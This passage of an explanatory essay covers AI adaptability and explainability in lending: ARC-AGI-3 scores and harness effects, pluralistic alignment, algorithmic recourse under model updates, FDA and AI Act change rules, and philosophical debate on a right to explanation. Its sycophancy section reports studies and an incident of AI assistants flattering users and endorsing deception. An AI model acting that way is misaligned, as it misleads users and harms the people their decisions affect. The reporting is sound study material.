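At the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs in which two slightly newer models also scored below 1%. The models often identified what a single action did but couldn't combine such observations into a theory of the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned how to rotate a container and pour paint, but not that it had to line up the container first. The models also misidentified new games as old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, then wasted actions on the wrong rules.

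Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and by November ARC Prize's results page listed several models at or near the maximum score, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Many smaller models remained far behind. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with static puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A lender that chooses a cheap model can't assume it adapts as well as the best ones.

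### The same model in two set-ups

A language model needs software called a harness to play these games. The harness passes each new grid to the model and sends the model's action back to the game. It also determines what the model can remember between turns.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and summarises long conversations. In September, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

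In November, the set-up also affected which model came first. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Claude Fable 5.2's score with the standard set-up, and his post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Standard set-up | Best score published by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
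| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

Both GPT models achieved their best scores with the adapted set-up. Claude Fable 5.2 presumably did too, given the gap between its two scores.

Memory seems to explain much of the difference. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had struggled to learn over time partly because the official harness discarded its reasoning and cut off old parts of the conversation. Thinking for longer can make up for some of this loss. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 62.7% at the highest reasoning effort to 17.5% at a low one with the standard set-up, but only from 98.6% to 98.0% with the adapted set-up.

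ARC Prize had good reason to be strict about harnesses. In its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around a few of the games. The same harness made no difference on another game. Much of the skill evidently came from the researchers. Keeping a model's own reasoning is different because it doesn't give the model any information about the games, and the people in the human tests could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

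Both scores are useful as long as the tester states the set-up. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) similarly says of its own tests that changing the task description or the available tools creates a different test. A lender should look at results for the set-up it plans to use.

The results are strong evidence that the best models can learn unfamiliar rules from experience. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the games are much simpler than lending, because their rules are fixed, their goals are clear once discovered, and the result of each action is visible immediately. The models also learn only within a game, without changing their parameters, so the test can't measure forgetting after new training.

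Developers may also have trained models on similar puzzles since the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private puzzle test on which Opus 5 improved much less than on ARC-AGI-3. On one game in the test that combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. These results are a reason to test adaptability on more than one family of tasks, though they don't prove that Anthropic targeted ARC-AGI-3.

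### Adapting to people's values

A system that handles new conditions well can still suit its users poorly, because they disagree about what it should do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways a model can accommodate such disagreement. A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a particular perspective, such as that of a religious tradition, when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population do.

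Distributional pluralism suits tasks such as predicting survey results, but it would be a poor way to decide on loans. If 70% of loan officers would approve an application and 30% would refuse it, a model that copied this distribution would approve about seven in ten identical applications, chosen at random, and refuse the rest. It would also copy any prejudice common among the officers.

Steering can go as far as fitting a system to one person. Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy in the Digital World*. Their software would stand between a person and digital services and act according to that person's moral preferences. They separate "hard ethics", which the law lays down for everyone, from "soft ethics", which covers choices the law leaves open. In simplified form, the system would choose

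best option = the option with the highest *u* among those the law allows

where *u* measures how well an option fits the person's values. A borrower's assistant could favour lenders that collect less personal data, even at a slightly higher interest rate, because that is a lawful choice and mostly the borrower's own business. It could not invent a higher income for a borrower who doesn't mind lying.

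A legal limit is necessary but may not be enough. Loan officers can lawfully hold different views about who deserves credit, and an assistant that adapted to those views would treat applicants differently depending on who opened their file. The draft ISO/IEC standard describes customising a system at its users' request, which gives applicants no influence over it because they aren't its users.

### Scoring the fit

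Researchers test distributional pluralism by comparing a model's answers with a survey. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used

alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers, in order. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the survey. Suppose a survey asks whether lenders should be allowed to use postcodes (the figures are invented):

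| | Never | Sometimes | Always | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Model A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.775 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.65 |

For Model A, 30% of the answers would have to move from "never" to "sometimes", and 15% from "sometimes" to "always", so W is 0.45 and the alignment is 1 − 0.45/2. Model B always gives the most popular answer, but it scores lower because half of the population chose other answers.

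Santurkar and colleagues compared the survey answers of models available at the time with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States and found substantial differences. Telling a model to answer like a member of a particular group reduced the differences somewhat but didn't remove them. Matching survey answers is also a limited measure, because a model that reproduces them may not apply the same values when it gives advice.

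The obvious measure for a model fitted to one person is how often it gives that person's answers to new questions. This score needs a realistic ceiling, because people don't always give the same answer when asked again. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) found that people who were repeatedly asked which of two patients should receive a kidney changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial cases. A model that matches someone's answers 85% of the time may therefore agree with that person about as often as they agree with themselves. Testers should also report the same model's score without any personal information, since it might do nearly as well by giving popular answers.

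### When adaptation becomes flattery

A model that adapts to its user may start telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They also found, in the human preference data that developers use for training, that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their views. Training a model on such preferences can therefore teach it to agree with its users.

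OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, even though it was adapting successfully as measured by user approval. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Sycophancy can harm people other than the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines AI advice about personal conflicts. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they still rated it as better advice. Asking users whether a system suits them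 is therefore a poor test for sycophancy.

A better test separates questions whose answers should depend on the user from those whose answers shouldn't. Which of two lawful loans suits a borrower can depend on the borrower's values. Whether an application supports a refusal shouldn't depend on what the loan officer hopes to hear. For questions of the second kind, a tester can calculate

sycophantic shift = agreement when the user favours a claim − agreement when the user rejects it

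Suppose the lender's assistant rates 85% of applications as supporting refusal when the officer leans towards refusing, but 45% of the same applications when the officer leans towards approving, a shift of 40 percentage points. Many applicants would not get a real second opinion, because the assistant would be repeating the officer's view. The lender could detect this by running each test application twice, with the officer's stated opinion reversed the second time. It could then withhold that opinion from the assistant until the assistant has given its own assessment.

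## Can a system that changes stay explainable?

Updating a model can make its decisions more accurate but also make explanations that people have already received out of date. Suppose that, six months after refusing the applicant, the lender refits its points scale to newer loans. The new scale deducts 11 points for missed payments and 2 for a flagged postcode, with no extra deduction for having both.

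| Applicant's records | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and flagged postcode | 40, refused | 47, refused |
| Flagged postcode only | 56, approved | 58, approved |
| Missed payments only | 52, approved | 49, refused |

When the lender refused the loan, it could truthfully say that removing either the missed payments or the flagged postcode would have been enough for approval. Under the new scale, removing the missed payments would still be enough, but an applicant who moved house because of this advice would miss the cut-off by one point. The new scale deducts fewer points for a flagged postcode, so the applicant gains less by moving.

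### Advice that stops working

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) examined what happens to such advice when developers retrain a model on data from a later period, another place or a corrected dataset. All three kinds of update could invalidate recommendations from the leading methods. The paper also proves a trade-off between how much a person must change to follow a recommendation and how likely an update is to invalidate it. An ordinary counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that reaches the target, so it tends to stop just past the cut-off, where a slight shift in the model can undo the result.

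*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced a method that plans for the worst case. In simplified form, it looks for an altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over δ in Δ: L[f(x′; θ + δ)] + λ c(x, x′)

The current model *f* has parameters θ, δ is a possible change to them, and Δ is the range of changes the lender wants to allow for. L is high when the model refuses the altered application, x′. The effort needed to get from the real application, x, to x′ is c, and λ sets how much that effort counts. For each x′, the calculation finds the allowed model change that is worst for it, then chooses the x′ with the best worst-case result.

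If the range contains only the lender's old and new scales, an applicant without missed payments scores at least 56, while one with an unflagged postcode might score only 49. The method would therefore recommend dealing with the missed payments. But if the lender also allowed for a version that deducts 11 points for a flagged postcode alone, neither change would be safe by itself, and the applicant would have to make both. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) notes that worst-case methods are usually criticised for this excessive caution, which burdens the people who follow the advice.

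Newer methods try to describe the likely updates more precisely. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) samples plausible models and looks for input changes on which they agree. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) derives a formal guarantee that a counterfactual stays valid if the model changes by no more than a given amount.

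### How much more do people have to change?

Researchers have usually tested each method against the kind of update it was built for, which makes their results hard to compare. Kostrzewa and Zięba (*Robust to Which Model Change?*, 2026) tested six robust methods and two standard ones against the same updates. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions were trained from different random starting parameters, on different data, or at a different network size, and others had slightly altered parameters.

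The HELOC dataset concerns home equity credit. The table shows how often recommendations that worked on the original model still worked on the altered ones, and the average change each method recommended, relative to how much each input typically varies.

| Method | Still valid | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counterfactuals | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Worst-case method, using LIME | 92.7% | 0.477 |
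| APΔS, built for small parameter changes | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE, which samples possible future models | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, moderate setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.367 |

RobX moves a recommendation towards past cases that the model approves by a wide margin. This made it the most reliable method, but its recommendations required changes two to three times as large as those of ordinary counterfactuals. APΔS did much worse on a breast cancer dataset than on other data, where it seemed reliable without requiring larger changes. Its recommendations on the breast cancer data survived 94% of small parameter changes but only 11% of retrainings from a new random start. On the credit data, 7% of the worst-case method's recommendations didn't work even on the current model.

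Even the most disruptive kind of update changed only 4.9% of predictions on average across the four datasets, yet ordinary advice on the credit data failed almost half the time. A lender therefore can't assume that its advice will still work because an update leaves most decisions unchanged. Kostrzewa and Zięba didn't test whether people could make the recommended changes or how long these would take, so following robust advice could take more effort or time than the distances suggest.

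### Measuring how far explanations drift

*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) measures explanation drift by comparing two sets of feature attributions for the same input:

drift = 1 − ρ

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the two sets, and the result is averaged over many inputs. The paper compares successive stages of training, but a lender could use the same formula to compare two released versions.

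It would miss the problem in the credit example. Compared with a clean record, the applicant's Shapley values change from −12 for missed payments and −8 for the postcode to −11 and −2. Missed payments rank first both times, so the drift is zero, although half of the advice has stopped working. *Delta-Audit* (2025) comes closer to what the lender needs, because it measures how a model's reliance on each input shifts between versions and links the shifts to changes in behaviour. The lender could also test its advice directly:

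advice survival = recommendations that still lead to approval / recommendations given

For this applicant, the result is 1 out of 2. The lender can calculate this for all recent refusals before releasing an update, if it has kept the recommendations.

Explanations of past decisions also become less accurate when applied to a new model. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested this on about 590,000 transactions, using models that flag unusual payments as possible fraud. Ozechi trained one model on the earliest 60% of the data and then froze it, but trained others on later data as well. In a form of deletion test, Ozechi replaced the five inputs each explanation ranked highest with typical values. Replacing the inputs chosen by the frozen model's explanations changed the updated models' scores 72% to 77% as much as replacing those chosen by the updated models' own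 explanations. The gap didn't grow over four successive periods.

Ozechi concludes that an explanation applies only to the model that produced it, and that organisations should generate new ones after every update. Even when the model was frozen, its explanations of its own scores lost about 9% of their effect as the data changed. Some of this loss may have occurred because the scores came to depend on more inputs, which would make any five of them matter less. The study covers one dataset and one type of model, so the percentages may not apply to lending.

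### When somebody else updates the model

A company that relies on a hosted language model may not decide when the model changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper written with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer's hiring tool. The tool's vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, and this significantly affects the tool's accuracy even though the retailer has changed nothing.

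The new model's explanations might differ in quality too. Young found that some models acknowledge planted cues much more often than others, so a replacement model could leave out an influence that the old one would have mentioned.

CERRE also describes how providers compare versions of a model by randomly sending some users' requests to the updated version. If a lender's provider did this, two people who applied on the same afternoon could receive decisions from different models, and the date of a decision wouldn't show which model had made it.

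### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers obtain approval for future changes when they first apply to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what the plan should contain. Lenders aren't subject to these rules, but they could write a similar plan:

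| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes | What a lender might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Refit the deductions every six months, using the same two records |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, evaluate performance and release the update | Use only loans with known outcomes; release the update only if accuracy falls in no region |
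| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together, including bias | Compare refusals by region and report advice survival |

The manufacturer must also state whether it will make the changes manually or automatically, and whether they will apply everywhere or only in some places. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a local change can be specific to one patient. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.

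According to an FDA webinar on the plans, a manufacturer can release an update to the device without a new application if the plan describes the change and the manufacturer has followed the plan's methods and met its performance targets. Otherwise it must follow the ordinary rules, which usually require a new application. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

In one of the FDA's examples, software highlights possible cancers in images taken with the help of a drug. The plan allows the manufacturer to make the software faster as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. Retraining makes it 20% faster with no significant loss of performance, so the manufacturer can release the new version. A version for use with a different dose of the drug isn't in the plan, so it needs a new application.

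The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users about changes, for instance through updated instructions or a version history. This helps the doctor who uses the device. A lender would need to go further, because a refused applicant never uses the scoring system and wouldn't see its version history.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act takes a similar approach. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*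 (2026) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

If the lender's provider had planned six-monthly refits in this way, the new points scale wouldn't require a new assessment. If the provider hadn't, the scale would require one if the refit affected something the Act regulates, such as accuracy. The definition doesn't mention advice that affected people have already received, so an update could invalidate all of it without triggering a review. A lender that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's legal duties.

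CERRE uses the retailer's hiring tool to show where the boundary is unclear. If the retailer starts using the tool to choose existing employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos, that is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool on the latest year of applications, which might shift its accuracy for different demographic groups, or lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. CERRE suggests that guidelines treat a significant effect on interpretability as a warning sign, along with effects on bias and robustness. By that criterion, replacing a points scale with a neural network should prompt a closer look even if accuracy improves.

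An update that is harmless in one system can also cause trouble in another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses this estimate to warn staff when a patient is getting worse. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those used to test it, so its warnings may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that connected systems can count as one system for high-risk classification. That doesn't settle who must reassess the connected systems after one of them is updated.

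The European system depends more on the provider's judgement. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas in Europe the provider of a credit system carries out its own conformity assessment, with no outside body involved. CERRE points out that the provider can choose how broadly to define the changes it foresees. A vague plan could cover almost anything, so the European guidelines would be better if they adopted the FDA's preference for a few specific, testable changes.

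### What a lender needs to keep

Suppose the applicant asks for a fuller explanation after the update. If the lender runs the old application through the new scale, it will find that an unflagged postcode raises the score only to 49, and may conclude that the postcode made no difference. In fact, the applicant would have got the loan without the flag. To explain the original decision correctly, the lender needs records from the time:

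| Record | Why the lender needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and cut-off | The same application scores 40 on one version and 47 on another |
| All inputs, including looked-up data | The postcode may no longer be on the lender's list |
| Settings | Prompts affect a language model's output, and the choice of baseline affects Shapley values |
| Score and explanation sent | They show what the lender told the applicant |
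| Results of any tests run at the time | They remain useful if nobody can run the old model |

The AI Act covers only part of this. Providers must keep technical documentation for 10 years after a high-risk system goes on the market, but it describes the system, not individual decisions. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a dispute as long as CK's over the phone contract. Privacy law is a reason not to keep personal data indefinitely, but the lender could reasonably keep these records until the applicant can no longer bring a claim.

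If the lender uses a hosted language model, it may be unable to keep the old version. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The agreement could include notice of updates and continued access to old versions. Without that access, the lender should run its checks when it makes the decision, such as repeating it without the postcode flag, because it may be unable to run them later.

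### Should lenders stop updating their models?

People who spend a year following a lender's advice can reasonably object if the lender then changes the rules, and regulators also have reasons to prefer a stable system. But a frozen model can harm people too. In Ozechi's study, the frozen model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A model trained on the third period's data scored 0.22 in the fourth, so retraining recovered only part of the loss.

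Freezing the lender's old scale would also have kept the postcode's influence. On the new scale, the lender refuses everyone with missed payments and approves everyone without them, wherever they live. Someone who objects to the use of postcodes might prefer this, but someone with missed payments and an unflagged postcode can no longer get a loan from this lender.

As a compromise, the lender could let the model change but honour earlier advice for a fixed period, such as a year. The applicant who moved house would get the loan because they would score 52 on the scale that applied when they received the advice. The lender would sometimes approve people whom the newer model rates as more likely to default. That could hurt the borrower as well as the lender, so the promise would need an exception for applicants whose estimated risk had risen sharply. It would also work only with occasional,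 scheduled updates, because if the model changed every night, the lender would have to keep hundreds of versions running to honour a year's advice.

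## Are people affected by an AI decision owed an explanation or a justification?

A lender that honours its earlier advice treats an explanation as something it owes the applicant. The law may require an explanation, but philosophers disagree about whether the lender would owe the applicant anything without such a law. They also disagree about whether it would owe only an explanation of what lowered the score, or also a justification for counting a postcode against the applicant.

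### Using and correcting the rules

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that affected people have a moral right to an explanation. The argument has four premises:

1. People have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers and to act effectively under the rules.
2. Secret or complicated decision procedures threaten that interest.
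3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Informed self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. It matters most when an institution has power over people who can't reasonably avoid it. A lender may be such an institution, since someone who needs credit to buy a home or pay for a degree has few alternatives to the credit system.

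To plan ahead, people need to know what behaviour generally leads to the result the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. To influence the rules or correct a mistake, they need to know the rules and the main reasons for them. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation therefore includes part of a justification. The lender would have to give its reasons for counting postcodes, but they wouldn't have to be reasons everybody should accept.

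A critic of the third premise might object that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, not an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint without receiving an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family. For example, somebody who loses a job offer because of a poor credit score probably doesn't know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that its link to trustworthiness is doubtful. Without knowing the employer's reason, they can't tell what to object to.

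The fourth premise faces a dilemma. An explanation that everyone can understand may be too inaccurate to use, while tailoring explanations to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a general description of the rules and free help from experts in using it, much as caseworkers help welfare claimants.

An Australian system for recovering welfare payments shows how useful a general description of a method can be. The system spread people's yearly income evenly across every fortnight. For example, if someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six, it would count 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight and bill the person for benefits they had been entitled to while out of work. After campaigners publicised the method, people could dispute their debts without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

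That worked because the mistake was in the rule itself. A general description of the lender's scale wouldn't reveal that a clerk had entered somebody else's missed payments in the applicant's file. Vredenburgh accepts that people need more personal explanations when it matters more to correct individual mistakes. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements, the right would rule out opaque procedures if people had no chance to learn how to meet the criteria.

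### Explaining power to the public

*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) derives a duty to explain from the ethics of power. Even if powerful people make good decisions, they threaten other people's freedom and equality unless they also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide. The public has to be able to tell whether they meet these conditions, which is possible only if powerful people can explain how they decide.

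In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random. The computer notifies only the people it chose and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders a resident to pick up some litter. The town did choose this constable, but nobody can confirm it, so the town has failed to give the constable authority.

Lazar also argues that if you can't tell whether others are treating you as an equal, then they aren't. This is debatable, because an applicant whom a secret system treats fairly seems to be treated as an equal without knowing it. The reply is that a social relation depends partly on how the people in it understand it. But the case for explanation can rest on the weaker claim that nobody can hold a lender to rules they cannot see.

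Strandburg (2019) observes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that much of the debate concerns explanations for the people a decision is about. Lazar thinks decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the whole political community. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to show a reasonably competent citizen, on request, that the system meets the standards. If publishing the details would help people game the system, the explanation can go to the public's representatives instead, so an applicant who is refused might learn nothing.

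The argument also applies less clearly to a private lender than to a government. A benefits office acts in the public's name, and a social media platform that enforces copyright law acts on the public's behalf, but most companies act only with the public's permission. Lazar holds that they must still be able to show that they have it, but the standards of fair procedure may not apply to them. Vredenburgh's argument fits the lender's case better because it depends on how much people need credit.

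Lazar argues that the lender can't replace an explanation with a justification, because a justification can show that a decision was acceptable without showing how anyone reached it. The lender might say that missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan. Even if that is true, this lender would have approved the applicant, who had 52 points, if their postcode had not been on its list. If the lender left the postcode out of its justification, it would be defending the refusal on grounds it didn't use.

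### Publishing the goals

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò propose another way to connect explanation with justification in *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021). An organisation would publish its system's goal, how it turned this goal into something measurable, and how well the system achieves it. They argue that if the goal and the performance are justifiable and the organisation applies the system consistently, all the system's decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions.

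Design publicity can reveal choices that an explanation of one refusal would leave out. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) describes a bank whose main goal is to avoid risky borrowers, even if that means turning away some safe ones. An applicant who learned only which records lowered their score wouldn't know that the bank had accepted this trade-off. But the applicant couldn't learn from design publicity whether the bank had used the right records in their case, so it can't replace an individual explanation.

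The lender may also have duties that come before any explanation. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023), Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, which involves both what they believe about a person and how they act on it. A lender that uses an opaque model can be unable to tell whether it has given an applicant this consideration. That is a good reason for the lender to understand its own model, but a weaker reason to tell the applicant anything, because a lender could in principle consider an application carefully and keep its reasons to itself.

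### Explanations for applicants or for loan officers?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that explanations are for the person who uses a system, so that a human stays in control and can accept, ignore, challenge or overrule the output. A loan officer can judge whether an applicant's debts are high enough, relative to their income, to justify a refusal. The applicant usually can't, so explaining the decision to them wouldn't give anyone meaningful control over it.

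In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) replies that explanations have two purposes. Loan officers need them to make their own informed decisions, which protects their autonomy. Applicants need them for warranted trust, meaning trust they have good reason to give. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) also base a right to an explanation on trust.

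Warranted trust requires more than a system that works. Cheon adopts the philosopher Karen Jones's view that a trustworthy person is competent and treats other people's reliance on them as a reason to act. A credit model can be competent, but only the people and institutions around it can respond to an applicant's interests. The applicant therefore has to decide whether to trust the whole arrangement, including the developers, the lender and the regulator. If nobody can tell what the model bases its decisions on, the applicant has little reason to think the process is fair.

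The weak point is the step from fairness to explanation, because an independent test of thousands of decisions could give the applicant some reason to trust the lender without explaining any of them. Still, Cheon has a good answer to Robbins. An explanation may not be enough for an applicant who lacks expertise, but that doesn't mean they don't need one. Vredenburgh's free experts could supply the missing knowledge. Applicants also know things a loan officer doesn't, such as that a missed payment belongs to a former partner.

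Cheon calls the duty to make algorithms explicable *prima facie*, meaning that it holds unless something outweighs it. More accurate diagnosis, the need for a very fast decision, or another person's privacy could do so.

### Which decisions need explaining?

Robbins also objects to requiring AI as such to be explainable, because the need for an explanation depends on the action rather than on who or what performs it. A parent will demand an explanation from a daughter who hits her brother, but not from one who suddenly starts to dance. Similarly, refusing a loan requires an explanation whether a person or a machine does it, but a move in a board game doesn't.

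Another example is a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks people should judge such a system by its accuracy, because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than before. As a footnote in the paper acknowledges, callers could be worse off, since operators might stop listening for signs that the system has missed. But the main point still holds, and a general rule against unexplainable AI could lead to avoidable deaths.

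Robbins agrees that lenders must explain refusals, and concludes that they shouldn't use opaque machine learning to make these decisions. Robbins also argues against trying to make the model explainable, because people can use an explanation to check a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they know that, they can write those considerations into ordinary software and don't need machine learning.

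The catch-22 leaves out how much each consideration should count. A lender may know that it can consider missed payments without knowing whether to deduct 8 points or 11 for them. It can learn the number from past loans and still check that the model uses nothing unacceptable, as with Rudin's readable models. The catch-22 is more of a problem for a lender that wants to use its model to find new considerations, because somebody would have to decide whether each one was acceptable.

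### Can a machine have reasons?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide what people want from an explanation. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long borrowing history. A long history might count because it indicates how responsibly someone uses credit, or only because people who have one tend to be richer. The applicant needs to know which in order to judge whether the decision was fair, but a model has no motives, so it has no reasons of this kind to give.

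Computer scientists may also be unable to identify the factors that made a difference in a complex model. And a right to this much information would require banks, schools and governments to be far more open than anyone expected when people made the decisions. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they favour the rich or reduce social mobility.

Even if the model has no reasons, the lender does, because it chose the data, the target and the cut-off. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but points out that owners often keep them secret. This supports a right to an explanation, which would oblige owners to disclose their reasons. A pattern that the model found by itself is a harder case, because the lender might be able to say only that the pattern predicts default. That explanation would at least be true, and the applicant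 could argue that it isn't a good enough reason.

Comparing outcomes across groups can reveal problems that explanations of individual decisions miss. Robbins describes a system for detecting cancerous moles that performs poorly on patients with dark skin. No explanation of a single result would show this. But fair results across groups can't show a loan applicant that the lender used the wrong payment history. Taylor leaves open how well information about outcomes would protect people's autonomy.

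### Is a reliable system enough?

The philosopher Alex London uses medicine to argue that reliability can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribe some treatments because trials show that they work, even though nobody knows how. Most patients would prefer such a treatment to a less effective one that doctors could explain. If a credit model performs well in tests, the applicant might not need an explanation any more than the patient does.

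Lazar replies that medicine has features that many other uses of AI lack. Researchers can run controlled trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. Lending differs on each point. The lender usually never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and it may profit from a cautious policy that turns away many good borrowers. It could get better evidence by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. This would help answer the objection about testing, but the applicant's interests would still differ from the lender's.

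Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases a right to an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

This depends partly on how rare the cases are, which is hard to find out without explaining a large sample of decisions. But rarity may not settle the question. Few court judgments are wrong enough to be overturned on appeal, but that is a poor reason to abolish appeals. In the Austrian phone contract case, good average performance would not have explained why the operator refused CK.

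Karlan and Kugelberg also ask why automated decisions should need more justification than similar decisions in other areas of science policy. This is a strong objection to rules that single out AI. It has less force against Vredenburgh's argument, which also covers human bureaucracies that outsiders cannot understand.

### Making sense of a refusal

A person can receive an explanation and still be unable to come to terms with what happened. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) use the term "hermeneutic harm" for the emotional and psychological pain that comes from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. It is a secondary harm that arises when someone tries to deal with an earlier event, just as a person might suffer trauma after a mugging.

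In one of their examples, a business owner with excellent accounts applies for a loan and an AI system rejects her. The bank sends her a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. At a meeting, its technical staff identify many of the factors in the model but can't say how particular parts of her application affected the result. She expected a strong application to succeed, and nothing she learns helps her reconcile this expectation with the refusal.

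A clearer explanation would probably help her. But Rebera and colleagues argue that hermeneutic harm would persist even if researchers could explain every model, because people also have to fit an event into their wider beliefs about how the world works and how others should treat them. The job and loan applicants in their examples are invented, so they show how the harm could arise but not how common it is.

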